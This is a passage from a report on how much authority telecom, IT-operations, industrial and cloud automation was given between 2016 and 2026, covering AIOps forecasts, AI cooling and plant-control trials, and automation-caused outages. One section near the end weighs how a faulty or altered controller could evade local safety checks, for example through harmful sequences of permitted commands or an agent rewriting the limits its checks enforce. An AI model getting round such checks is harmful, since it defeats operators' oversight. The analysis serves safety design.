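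Telefónica has set a harder target. It averages its level across every part of the network and every kind of work, and it wants to reach 3.75 by 2028 and 4 by 2030 in Spain, Brazil and Germany. TelecomTV's *Telefónica advances autonomous network plan, activates edge sites* (2026) lists the 12 level 4 "use cases" that the company counted at the end of 2025. Judging by their names, several help people plan or diagnose, including one that plans where to lay customers' fibre, a digital twin of the German transport network and a virtual assistant for repair tickets. Others seem to act on the live network, such as one that finds and resolves faults in Brazil's 5G core network.

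Level 4 announcements became much more common in 2026. TM Forum's count of level 4 certifications rose from 15 at six operators to 53 at 20 operators in about a year, and 87% of them came from Asia, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). Each certification tends to be narrow. NBN Co in Australia received one for managing a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades its fixed wireless service. Its AI agent predicts the problem, finds the cause, applies a fix and can undo it, with no human intervention "in the standard operational flow". Malaysia's DNB received one for three of the five categories of base-station fault, as Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026) reported. DNB says those three account for 98% of its incidents, although the remaining 2% could include the most serious.

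In a survey for IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6% of operators said their networks as a whole were highly autonomous, and 22% expected to reach level 4 within three years. TM Forum found that 81% of operators were aiming for level 4 or above by 2030. Telecoms Tech News reported that the research firm TeckNexus, which follows 50 operators, found none that had removed human review of exceptional cases.

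### Where operators let software act

Bain's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks* analysed self-assessments by 45 operators. They averaged 3.9 for energy saving but only 1.9 for network change management, which covers changes to equipment and settings, from service setup to network upgrades. Bain put most operators at level 1 or 2 across their whole networks. The average score on tested scenarios had risen by about 1.1 points in a year, to 3.7, but operators choose which scenarios to test, and Bain found that the leaders were starting with the easier ones.

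Energy saving suits automation partly because a few suppliers make most of the equipment. Anhui's system, for example, collects data from 4G and 5G sites made by only four suppliers, ZTE, Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson. An operator also has thousands of cells that do nearly the same thing, so a system can apply what it learns from one cell to the next. A bad decision often affects only one cell, and waking the cell reverses it. Ordinary companies rarely have a task this uniform in which mistakes do so little harm, except perhaps choosing between two connections in SD-WAN. Operators also have a stronger reason to automate because they have far more equipment to look after.

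Change management mostly lacks these advantages. Bain attributes its low scores to old support systems that span several suppliers and parts of the network, and to data split between departments. Andrea Folgueiras, Telefónica's chief technology and information officer, told TelecomTV, in *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* (2026), that a network can't be autonomous with a process built ten years ago. A faulty upgrade can also take down far more than one cell. Operators have delegated the most where mistakes are local and easy to undo, and the least in the work that gives the broadest control over the network.

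## 2016 to 2026: AIOps, from forecasts to what the products did

Ordinary companies run far fewer machines than telecom operators, but their IT departments can still receive more alerts than anyone can read. Osborn's *How BigPanda maximizes the value of Event Intelligence Solutions* (2025) reported that Gamma, a European supplier of communication services, could review only 3% of its alerts. AIOps products apply machine learning to monitoring data to detect, group, diagnose or fix faults. Only fixing faults requires write access, so the history of AIOps shows how much authority companies gave to software that had already found the problem.

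Gartner coined "AIOps" in 2016 as short for "algorithmic IT operations", according to ITPro Today's *IT Culture Has Not Caught up to Artificial Intelligence Operations--Yet*. Gartner (2017) was still using the "algorithmic" version that April. According to the software company Splunk, Gartner changed the "AI" to mean "artificial intelligence" within about a year of coining the term. That may be why some vendors date the term to 2017.

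### The forecasts

In Gartner's April 2017 press release, the analyst Pankaj Prasad described analytics software that was beginning to trigger the best action automatically as well as recommend it. He warned buyers that their main difficulty would be separating marketing jargon from what the products could do. The release forecast that by 2019, 25% of global enterprises would have "strategically implemented an AIOps platform supporting two or more major IT operations functions".

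Masood and Hashmi (2019), in *AIOps*, quote a longer-range forecast from Gartner's *Market Guide for AIOps Platforms*. Gartner expected 40% of large enterprises to use big data and machine learning by 2022 to support and "partially replace" monitoring, service desk and automation work, up from 5% at the time.

Gartner's *Predicts 2019*, from February of that year, contains four more:

- By 2020, 90% of the traditional tools that group alerts within one area, such as the network, would fail to provide accurate monitoring and diagnosis.
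- By 2023, 40% of DevOps teams, which both write and run software, would add "AIOps platform capabilities" to their monitoring tools.
- By 2023, 30% of large enterprises would monitor their modern systems exclusively with AIOps and with tools that measure what users experience, up from 5% in 2018.
- AIOps would "eventually" lead to "self driving" IT operations.

In a January 2019 survey by the consultancy BCG, about 15% of chief information officers said they were using AIOps, and more than 40% planned to start by the end of 2021. In an undated APMdigest article, an employee of the monitoring company New Relic repeated an estimate that the market for AIOps platforms would grow from about $2.5 billion in 2018 to $11.02 billion in 2023. By 2022 Gartner had replaced its numerical forecasts with a general claim, which BMC, another vendor, quoted: "There is no future of IT operations that does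 not include AIOps."

Most of these forecasts are about how many companies use a product. Only the phrases "partially replace" and "self driving" describe software doing people's work, and no forecast covers how often the software would change a live system without approval.

### From 400 alerts to one incident

In *How IBM Cloud Pak for AIOps delivers unified operations management*, Bailey describes how IBM's product, which he helps run, processes alerts.

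Suppose a switch in a company's data centre fails at 2:14 in the morning. The switch connects 40 servers, which support 18 applications and two customer web pages. Each server is checked once a minute, and the failed checks produce 200 alerts in five minutes. Each application reports an error every 30 seconds, which adds 180. The switch's own monitor adds 10, and the two web pages add another 10. By 2:19 the company has 400 alerts from several monitoring tools.

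The platform has already built a map of which applications run on which servers and which switches connect those servers. IBM's product combines the partial maps in a company's existing tools and can add the company's configuration management database, which lists equipment and software and how they connect.

The platform first collects the alerts in one place. IBM advertises over 90 ready-made connections to other tools and says large customers can produce millions of events a day. The platform then merges repeats, which leaves 61 distinct alerts: one for the switch, 40 for servers, 18 for applications and two for web pages. It can also suppress alerts that follow a regular pattern, such as a warning that appears whenever the nightly backup runs.

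Next, the platform groups alerts that began at about the same time. This group includes all 61 alerts and a warning about a full disk at a branch office. The dependency map shows no connection between the disk and the switch, so the platform moves the warning to a separate incident.

To find a probable cause, the platform looks for a component whose failure would explain the whole group. Products do this in different ways, but a simple score shows the idea. Let A be the set of components raising alerts, and let D(c) be a suspect c together with everything that depends on it. The score is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either:

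score(c) = |A ∩ D(c)| / |A ∪ D(c)|

The switch scores 61/61, or 1. A database server that supports 10 of the applications and both web pages scores only 13/61, or about 0.21, because its failure would not explain the other 48 alerts. The room's power supply would explain all 61 alerts, but if it feeds ten such switches, it scores 61/611, or about 0.10, because most of what it powers is still working.

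Finally, the platform searches closed tickets for similar incidents and recommends a runbook, a set procedure, often scripted, for a known problem. In this case it might find that an engineer fixed the same kind of failure last year by restarting the switch. Bailey says such a script can run automatically or when an engineer clicks a button.

Before the script runs, the platform has turned 400 alerts into one incident but changed nothing on the network. These steps don't require much intelligence either. Nick Heudecker, a former Gartner analyst, wrote in Cribl's *From AIOps to Event Intelligence* (2025) that most AIOps products relied on rules and statistics rather than AI.

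### What buyers got

In 2017 the Gartner analyst Colin Fletcher listed the benefits companies had seen so far, in an interview published as APMdigest's *Q&A*. They could see data from many systems on one screen, keep up with new technologies, and group alerts to reduce noise and speed up diagnosis. In 2019 Gartner still described companies as using the platforms to group events. It warned that companies without data science skills would struggle to do more than group events and spot anomalies.

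Six years later, the position was roughly the same. Many IT operations teams had realised limited value beyond grouping events and reducing noise, according to IBM's *Gartner Market Guide for Event Intelligence Solutions*, a summary of the guide Gartner published in March 2025. Teams could not justify the cost and were reconsidering their vendors. Gartner had done more than any other firm to promote AIOps, so its report of limited value is stronger evidence than a competitor's would be.

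Heudecker described buyers who expected automation and got integration projects that lasted months. He thought companies benefited mainly from cleaning up their data and working practices, which they had to do before they could install the product. His employer sells tools for managing monitoring data, so he has reason to emphasise this, but his account fits Gartner's.

The 2025 guide also renamed the market "event intelligence solutions". Osborn quoted Gartner as saying the new name would direct attention to the intended use, applying AI to events from monitoring tools. By then vendors were using "AIOps" for almost any operations product that contained AI. The new name is narrower and describes what customers had been using the products for.

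Gartner published the next guide on 5 May 2026. According to BigPanda's *Gartner Market Guide for Event Intelligence Solutions, 2026*, Gartner advised IT leaders to separate the hype of AIOps from the value they can achieve, and found that generative AI was renewing interest. PagerDuty's *Gartner Market Guide for Event Intelligence Solutions* advertises the same document as a guide to "closed-loop automation", in which software repairs faults without human intervention. Both companies sell event intelligence products, so their summaries are weak evidence of how much automated repair customers allow.

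Gartner's market definition, in Gartner Peer Insights' *Event Intelligence Solutions Reviews and Ratings* (updated April 2026), lists five mandatory features. A product can meet the one called "remediation and automation" by recommending a response, automating it or triggering an outside tool, so it can qualify without write access to a customer's systems. The *2026 Constellation ShortList*, from the analyst firm Constellation Research, likewise describes early uses as assisting people during incidents. It expects more closed-loop repair "over time", where Gartner wrote "eventually" in 2019.

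### Why automatic repair lagged

Incomplete dependency maps are a well-supported reason. Zhao and colleagues point out that the relationships between services, versions and servers change whenever a company scales a system or releases software. Monitoring tools may also record only a sample of traffic, and repeated requests can make a service affected by a fault look worse than the one that caused it. Osborn acknowledges that equipment inventories quickly go out of date. BigPanda, where he works, sells a feature that adds missing items to a customer's inventory when they appear in alerts.

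The harm a bad map does depends on whether a person or a script acts on it. Suppose the company moved its 40 servers to a new switch last month, but the map still shows them on the old one, which now serves other machines. When the new switch fails, the old one scores 60/62, or about 0.97, and the platform wrongly identifies it as the cause. An engineer might lose a few minutes checking the old switch, but a script that restarts it would also cut off the machines it now serves.

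Poor data helps explain why AIOps disappointed in general, but it is a weaker explanation for why companies accepted its groupings and not its repairs. StackState's *What is AIOps?* quotes a Gartner finding that adopters were struggling with the cost and complexity of managing data and with its quality at the source. But poor data also makes grouping and diagnosis worse, and customers found those useful anyway.

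Machine learning needs many examples, and serious faults are rare. Researchers often test their methods on faults they caused deliberately, and Zhao and colleagues warn that such tests do not establish how a method would handle natural failures. Researchers may use deliberate faults because real examples are scarce, though companies also have reasons to keep their incidents private. But rarity cannot explain why people still repair common faults. In Malik's history of cloud operations, simple rules were already fixing familiar faults before machine learning arrived.

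There is little evidence that companies held back because of legal liability. In the second part of his interview with APMdigest, Fletcher listed the barriers to adoption as fear of job losses, cost, bad experiences with earlier products, lack of skills and reluctance to change, and did not mention liability. He was discussing adoption, though, and a company can adopt a tool without letting it act.

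The broader worry about who answers for a wrong action has more support. IBM's product can run the same script with or without a click, so for a known fault, whether it runs unattended depends more on the customer's decision than on the technology. The engineers behind Cariden MATE told Pepelnjak that customers let it propose network changes but not make them. Telecom operators have also delegated the most in areas where mistakes are small and easy to reverse.

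Customers have also had little evidence to reassure them. Zhao and colleagues' audit included two language-model systems that could make changes, and neither came with a controlled comparison of results in a live service. Vitria, which sells AIOps software, conceded in 2026 that the open question is whether a platform's intelligence is trustworthy enough to act.

The harm a wrong action can do probably explains the most, and bad maps make wrong actions more likely. A wrong repair by the software can cause a new outage, whereas badly grouped alerts waste some of an engineer's time.

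### The case for less noise

Less noise and faster diagnosis may still have been worth paying for. In the switch example, 400 alerts at two in the morning could wake four teams (network, servers, applications and web), each starting its own investigation. When the alerts are grouped into a single incident, it goes to the network team with the likely cause attached.

Osborn reported that BigPanda's customers often cut alert noise by 80% within eight weeks, and that Gamma cut it by 93%. If Gamma had been reviewing three alerts out of every hundred, the same effort would then cover three out of seven, or about 43%. This optimistically assumes that a grouped alert takes no longer to read than a single one, but the improvement would be large even if it took twice as long.

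These vendor figures count the alerts that disappeared but don't show whether any of those alerts mattered. A platform that grouped alerts only by time would add the branch office's full-disk alert to the switch incident, and an engineer might close it with the rest. Osborn also reported 69% fewer incidents at the software company Autodesk, partly because of BigPanda's product, but merging alerts can reduce the number of recorded incidents even when just as many things break.

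Gartner's critical 2025 guide accepts that teams got noise reduction. AIOps platforms were also among the fastest-growing parts of a $19.2 billion market for monitoring and analysis software in 2023, according to Gartner's *Market Share Analysis* (2024). Sales reflect buyers' hopes as well as the results they get, however, and the complaints about cost came later.

The modest version of AIOps gave companies much of the benefit without requiring them to give up control of their systems. Engineers still made the repairs, so they kept some of the practice that Bainbridge thought they needed.

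### Scorecard

In 2019 Gartner graded two of its own older forecasts. In 2013 it had forecast that 75% of large enterprises would have more than four kinds of automation technology by 2015, and it judged this on target. In 2014 it had forecast that machine learning would be a mainstream skill among application developers by 2018, and it judged this a miss. Gartner deliberately picked one success and one failure, so the two don't show how often its forecasts were right. The successful forecast was again about owning tools, and Gartner noted that having so many had raised costs and fragmented skills.

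The 25% forecast is the easiest of the AIOps forecasts to judge. BCG found about 15% of chief information officers using AIOps at all in January 2019, while Gartner's forecast required a strategic platform that supported at least two functions. The forecast could have come true only if companies had adopted AIOps very quickly during the rest of that year.

The forecast of exclusive use looks more fundamentally wrong, because Gartner's current definition requires these products to collect alerts from other monitoring tools, so they mostly sit on top of the tools they were supposed to replace. The market estimate for 2023 would have made AIOps platforms about 57% of Gartner's monitoring and analysis market, which also included several other large categories.

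| Forecast | Source | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of global enterprises have a strategic AIOps platform by 2019 | Gartner, 2017 | Probably missed | About 15% used any AIOps in January 2019 |
| 40% of large enterprises use machine learning to support and partly replace operations work by 2022 | Masood and Hashmi, quoting Gartner | Untestable | "Partially replace" has no threshold |
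| 90% of traditional alert-grouping tools fail by 2020 | Gartner, 2019 | Untestable | No definition of failure |
| More than 40% of chief information officers start using AIOps by the end of 2021 | BCG, 2019 | Untestable | Stated plans; no later count seems to use the same question |
| 40% of DevOps teams add AIOps capabilities by 2023 | Gartner, 2019 | Untestable, possibly met | Some staff don't know that their tools include AIOps features, according to APMdigest |
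| 30% of large enterprises use only AIOps and user-experience tools for modern systems in 2023 | Gartner, 2019 | Untestable, probably missed | AIOps products depend on other monitoring tools |
| AIOps platforms are an $11.02 billion market in 2023 | APMdigest, undated | Probably missed | Would be over half of a $19.2 billion market with several other categories, though definitions may differ |
| AIOps "eventually" leads to self-driving IT operations | Gartner, 2019 | Untestable | No date; early uses in 2026 still centred on assisting people |

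## 2016 to 2026: AI control of process plants and data-centre cooling

Industrial plants let machines act without approval long before IT departments did. A refinery's valves, pumps and heaters need constant small corrections, more than any crew could make by hand. Plant engineers have therefore spent decades deciding which corrections a machine may make alone and what should stop it when it goes wrong, and AI had to work within those limits.

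### How a plant is controlled

The bottom layer consists of feedback loops. Suppose a tank should stay half full while liquid flows in at a varying rate. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares it with the setpoint, which is the target value. If the level is too high, the controller opens the outlet valve further. Most such loops use PID control, which Nicolas Minorsky proposed in 1922:

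u(t) = K₁e(t) + K₂∫e(t)dt + K₃(de/dt)

Here e is the measured level minus the setpoint, and u is how far to open the valve. The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has persisted, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃, and the loop then runs continuously without anyone approving its moves. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, acknowledges that this method performs poorly when there are several disturbances at once or the setpoint changes often.

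Many plants have an optimiser above the loops. It uses a mathematical model to predict how the plant will respond and sends the loops new setpoints. For example, it might lower the tank's target level before an expected surge. Large buildings usually have a simpler system, with fixed rules for which cooling machines to run and their target temperatures.

Operators in a control room watch all this, change setpoints, and take over valves when the automation performs poorly. A separate safety system follows simple, fixed rules, such as shutting off the feed if the pressure passes a limit. It usually has its own sensors and valves, so it still works when the control system fails. Plants also have interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold.

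Yokogawa offers AI for three jobs in this structure. The AI can suggest setpoints to operators, enter the setpoints itself, or move the valves directly. None of these jobs includes operating the safety system.

### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the fans, pumps and chillers that cool Google's servers. DeepMind reported that it cut the cooling bill by 40%. Data-centre operators decided whether to follow each recommendation and made the changes themselves. Two years later, Google let AI control the cooling directly.

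The operators then asked for more automation, the opposite of what Cariden MATE's customers had wanted. Gamble and Gao (2018) recount in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and wanted to know whether they could get the savings without the manual work.

Under the new system, software in Google's cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. The software discards any option whose effect it cannot predict confidently, then picks the one that uses the least energy within the operators' safety limits. A local control system at the data centre checks the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them.

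If the AI breaks a limit anyway, control passes automatically and gradually to a neutral state, so that the equipment doesn't jolt. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time and return to the old fixed rules. In the terms used earlier, this is review by exception, and the AI does not control the exit from AI mode.

MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the system was managing cooling at several data centres by itself. Gamble and Gao put the saving at 12% when Google introduced direct control and at about 30% nine months later. That was less than the 40% reported for the advisory system, although the two figures may use different baselines. One explanation, from Gamble and Gao, is that Google limited the AI to a narrower range of settings when it stopped requiring approval, accepting smaller savings for safety. The figures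 are Google's own measurements of its system.

Researchers disagree about whether Google's method is reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions which ones earn the most reward. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes it that way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, because the public record could equally fit a controller that predicts and then optimises. Google delegated the same amount of authority in either case.

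### Two buildings with a proper comparison

The clearest evidence that such a controller saves energy comes from ordinary buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests that Google, DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane ran at two sites. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

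Every five minutes the AI chose 12 settings, including water temperatures and which machines to run. It had to respect 59 limits on the settings themselves, which the software could guarantee, and 24 limits on the results, such as how warm the water became, which it could only predict. It did this by testing about 100,000 permitted combinations on a group of separately trained neural networks. For each combination, the networks' average prediction is μ and the spread of their predictions is σ. A combination survived only if

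μ + ασ ≤ u

where u is the limit and α sets how cautious the system should be. Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F and α is 1. If the networks predict 44.5°F with a spread of 0.2, the combination passes, at 44.7. If they predict 44.2°F with a spread of 1.0, it fails, at 45.2, even though the predicted temperature is lower. Among the survivors, the AI normally chose the one with the lowest energy use, again adding a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it picked a less certain option in order to learn from the result.

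The building's own control system could alter the settings before they reached the equipment. If the AI found no safe option, it handed control back to the existing rules.

For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex, and stayed within the comfort limits about as often as the rules did. Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, so Trane's controller was better than those in most buildings.

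The saving was smallest when the weather was hot and demand was high, because the machines were running near full capacity, which left the AI few choices. The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so they provide little evidence of how the AI would perform in a heatwave.

Much of the work went into stating the limits. Building managers can recognise a problem when they see one, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some of their limits conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action, while others were so tight that the old rules broke them too. Companies that tried intent-based networking had a similar problem when they had to state goals for networks full of exceptions. Temperature sensors also drifted, and the AI learned to correct for some of the errors. This helps efficiency, but the AI may then act on different temperatures from those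 on the operator's screen.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats these tests as two field experiments, not as evidence of broad, lasting use. The 2024 review lists a few other deployments, including cooling at sites run by the Canadian telecom operator TELUS and at a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in Northern Europe.

### Two valves at a chemical plant

Yokogawa gave its AI more direct control over a much smaller piece of equipment, a distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant, which belonged to the chemical company JSR, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The column separates substances by boiling them, which is difficult because their boiling points are close together. Operators have to keep the liquid level in the column steady, and they try to heat it with waste heat instead of fresh steam as far as possible. Rain or snow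 can upset the balance by suddenly changing the temperature.

Two valves control the level and the heat. Feedback loops and an optimiser had both failed to control them, so operators adjusted the valves by hand around the clock.

The project ran from August 2020 to February 2022. Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design data to train a reinforcement-learning program. The engineers then checked the program's choices against operating records, including periods when something had gone wrong. In the next stage the AI proposed valve positions from live data, and operators typed them in if they agreed. The companies connected the AI to the valves only after that stage. The main change was that the same software now set the positions itself.

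The AI ran the valves for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reported that all the product met its specifications and that people basically only had to monitor. The plant's interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed in place, and the companies had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff said the AI worked within 5% either side of the target level. A manager recalled operators phoning several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

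The AI ran for almost a year in total before the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant ran stably while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and that it used 40% less steam than under manual control. The companies described no side-by-side test like the one in Trane's buildings, so part of that saving could have other causes. According to the 2023 announcement, one strength of the system was that the same control model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but the companies' later account describes a new, more stable version that started work in April 2022, after the shutdown.

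Staff told Yokogawa that they had no worries, because they could stop the AI and go back to the normal control system. But that system had never been able to run these two valves, so operators would have to move them by hand, a skill they no longer practise every day. ENEOS Materials also named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's problems. This is close to the situation Bainbridge described, although here the result of clumsy manual control would probably be wasted steam and some spoiled butadiene for a few days.

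### Trials since 2024

In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger project with the oil company Saudi Aramco at the Fadhili gas plant. The plant uses an amine solution to remove acidic gases such as hydrogen sulphide from raw natural gas, then heats the solution with steam to drive the gases off so that it can use the solution again. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* reported that several coordinated AI agents now control this process directly. These agents are reinforcement-learning controllers like the one in Japan, not language models.

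Yokogawa again started with a simulator, then introduced the agents one subsection at a time, and finally connected them to the plant's control system with the interlocks intact. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use, and far fewer manual interventions. Running one process with several agents is an advance over controlling two valves, but the results are early and come from the companies involved.

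Honeywell, an American competitor, sells Experion Operations Assistant, which advises plant operators. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* describes a pilot at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The assistant forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm would have sounded, and the operators decided what to do. The article does not give the number of false warnings, which matters to operators who already have too many alarms. Honeywell released the product in April 2026, and Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gave a shorter average warning of 5 to 10 minutes for the pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies.

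Honeywell also plans to install an AI platform at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria, where it will help engineers find bottlenecks and evaluate possible adjustments. Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery* reported the company's preliminary estimate of more than $60 million a year in gross benefits. If that estimate is roughly right, a refinery can get a lot of value from AI that has no write access.

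### The vendors' levels and the plants

Yokogawa's *What are autonomous operations?* sets out a six-level autonomy scale much like the telecom industry's: manual (0), semi-automated (1), automated (2), semi-autonomous (3), autonomous orchestration (4) and autonomous operations (5). At level 5 people have no role in running the plant. Yokogawa's *What is IA2IA?* extends the idea beyond process control to planning, supply chains, field work, maintenance and engineering, and acknowledges that it would be very difficult for a company to jump straight to the top level.

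Konings, marketing director for Yokogawa Europe, wrote in an undated article that most companies in the process industry were near the bottom of the scale, at "automated" or below, and that those at "semi-autonomous" might stay there for a long time while technology, trust and the workforce caught up. Holmes, in *A Journey Toward Autonomous Operations*, repeats the passage word for word and adds that completely autonomous plants are unlikely in the short to mid-term. The two articles therefore count as one opinion, but it is useful because a company that sells autonomy has little reason to understate how much of it customers already have.

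Yokogawa's scale describes whole facilities, but its best results are for single processes. Yokkaichi is not a level 4 plant just because its butadiene column runs without human approval. Telecom operators also score higher on single jobs than on the network as a whole.

In 2021 Yokogawa surveyed 534 decision makers at 390 manufacturing companies, and 42% said that using AI to optimise plant processes would have a significant impact on industrial autonomy within three years. This forecast can't be tested because "significant impact" has no threshold. By the end of those three years, Yokogawa was showcasing direct AI control on one distillation column.

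### Why plants move slowly

Much of the delay comes from engineering work. The Yokkaichi project took a year and a half for two valves and needed a simulator of that column. Two distillation columns may have little in common beyond their operating principle, whereas the cells in a telecom operator's network are more alike. Plants also keep equipment for decades, and older machines often lack the computing power and standard data formats that AI needs. Engineers can make some changes only during a planned shutdown.

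Safety approval is another obstacle. On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cyber-security agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires, and that existing international standards for AI mostly concern ordinary IT. A regulator may also want to know why a system made a decision, which is hard to establish for a neural network.

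The agencies arrange their examples of AI by the levels of the Purdue Model, a common map of industrial networks.

| Level | What is there | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a known safe state |
| 2 | Control-room systems for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
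| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Predicting maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for workflow, analysis of exported data |

Only the level 1 entry involves AI acting on the plant. The agencies advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also want companies to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and staff to keep their manual skills.

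The trials follow this advice well on fallbacks but give AI more authority than it recommends. No person approves the Yokkaichi controller's moves. The agencies also prefer plants to send data out without giving outside systems lasting access, but Google's cooling software sends commands in from the cloud every five minutes. Google uses local checks to address the same danger. The guidance is voluntary.

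The European Union's AI Act is binding and classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers and users of high-risk AI must manage risks, keep records and provide human oversight, among other duties. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The infrastructure list does not include synthetic-rubber plants, and software that only saves energy may not count as a safety component if a separate system catches its mistakes.

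### If the controller misbehaved

An AI cooling a data centre could waste electricity if it were defective or an attacker had altered it, by choosing the least efficient settings the limits allow. It could also keep the water as warm as permitted on the hottest day of the year, leaving less time to react if a chiller failed, or switch machines on and off until they wore out early. At Yokkaichi, a bad controller could waste steam, spoil product, or push the column towards conditions that trigger a safety shutdown, which would prevent an accident but stop production.

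The controller could not apply a setting outside the local limits, because a separate system would reject it. It also could not stop operators from leaving AI mode or do anything unrelated to the plant. The software in Trane's buildings takes 62 numbers as input and produces 25 predictions, which a search program uses to pick settings. The software does not use language or write code, and it has no account on any other system.

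These protections have gaps. A check that compares each command with a fixed limit can miss a harmful sequence of permitted commands, such as raising and lowering the water flow every few minutes. People must also think of the right limits, which Luo and colleagues found difficult. If one cloud service controls cooling at many sites, a fault could change the cooling at all of them at once while every local check passes. The effects would then be much wider than any single site's engineers had planned for.

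An AI agent with write access to the engineering software could change the limits that the local checks enforce, and the checks would then approve commands they would previously have rejected. A safety system on separate hardware could still shut the plant down, as long as the agent had no access to it. The agencies expect vendors to sell devices with AI that helps engineer and modify controls, and they recommend extra points for human intervention wherever AI updates the control logic.

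## 2019 to 2025: cloud outages caused by automation

Cloud companies, like refineries, use conventional automation to make constant small corrections. But one program at a cloud company can change far more than a valve controller can, and when its checks fail it can cut off services on several continents. The programs involved in the outages below followed rules that engineers had written, and none of them used a language model.

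### What the companies had automated

By 2020, Facebook's software was repairing faulty servers by itself and sent a technician a ticket only when it couldn't fix the fault (Facebook, 2020). New hardware kept producing faults that had no repair rule yet, so the company was also using machine learning to predict repairs. At Google, the software that assigns programs to machines also cleared machines for maintenance. At Amazon, automation maintained hundreds of thousands of internet address records for one database service.

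Studies by these companies explain why they wanted software to do more of the work. In *Evolve or Die*, Govindan, Minei and colleagues (2016) analysed over 100 serious failures in Google's networks and found them spread evenly among the equipment that carries traffic, the control plane that directs it, and the systems engineers use to manage the network. *CAPA*, a later paper from Google, calls management operations a major source of network outages. It adds that engineers know how to prevent many of these outages, but that companies have struggled to enforce good practice.

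Meza (2018) and his co-authors studied seven years of incidents in Facebook's data-centre networks. According to MaisonBisson's *Common root causes of intra data center network incidents at Facebook*, they attributed 17% to routine maintenance, 13% to wrong settings and 11% to accidents such as disconnecting a device. Failing hardware caused 13% and bugs in the devices' software 12%. So at least 41% of incidents came from people or programs working on the network, compared with 25% from faults in the equipment. The categories don't separate engineers' mistakes from those made by scripts. The study also leaves out the many failures that spare equipment kept from affecting Facebook's services.

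### Google, June 2019

Google runs its network's control plane as a set of programs on its own machines. Each location has several independent copies of the cluster management software that controls these programs, so one copy can fail without harm. Each program's label determines what happens when its machine needs maintenance. Usually the software moves the program to another machine, or stops it and restarts it afterwards.

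Google Cloud (2019) traced the outage of 2 June 2019 to three combined mistakes. Engineers had set the network control programs to stop during maintenance, and had made the management software that ran those programs eligible for a rare type of maintenance. The program that starts maintenance also had a bug that let it shut down several independent copies of the management software at once, even in different locations. At 11:45 a.m. Pacific time, it began maintenance in one location and stopped the network control programs in several.

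The automation could stop any program whose label allowed it. Google relied on independent copies to contain failures, but a single program could control all of them.

Google had designed the network to keep running for a while without its control plane, and it did so for several minutes before the routes between the affected locations disappeared. Four cloud regions in North and South America became unreachable. Data Center Frontier reported that YouTube's global views fell by 10% and traffic to Google's cloud storage by 30%.

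Engineers received an alert within two minutes but needed over an hour to find the cause and halt the automation. Their diagnostic tools were competing for bandwidth on the same congested network, and some engineers had to travel to secure facilities. The affected locations had also lost the network's settings, because every copy of the control plane there had stopped. Engineers had to rebuild and redistribute the settings before capacity could return, and full service resumed at 16:10.

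### Facebook, October 2021

It is less clear how far automation was to blame for Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021. The company's backbone is the private network that connects its data centres. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity disconnected all of it. Facebook (2021) reported that "a command was issued", which leaves open whether an engineer typed it or a script ran it. Communications of the ACM asked for details of the audit tool that should have stopped the command, and the company declined to add anything. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk by a Meta engineer, called the cause configuration changes from commands that were part of routine maintenance. (To drain a router is to move traffic off it.)

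The audit tool was automation with the power to refuse a command. It had a bug and let this one through.

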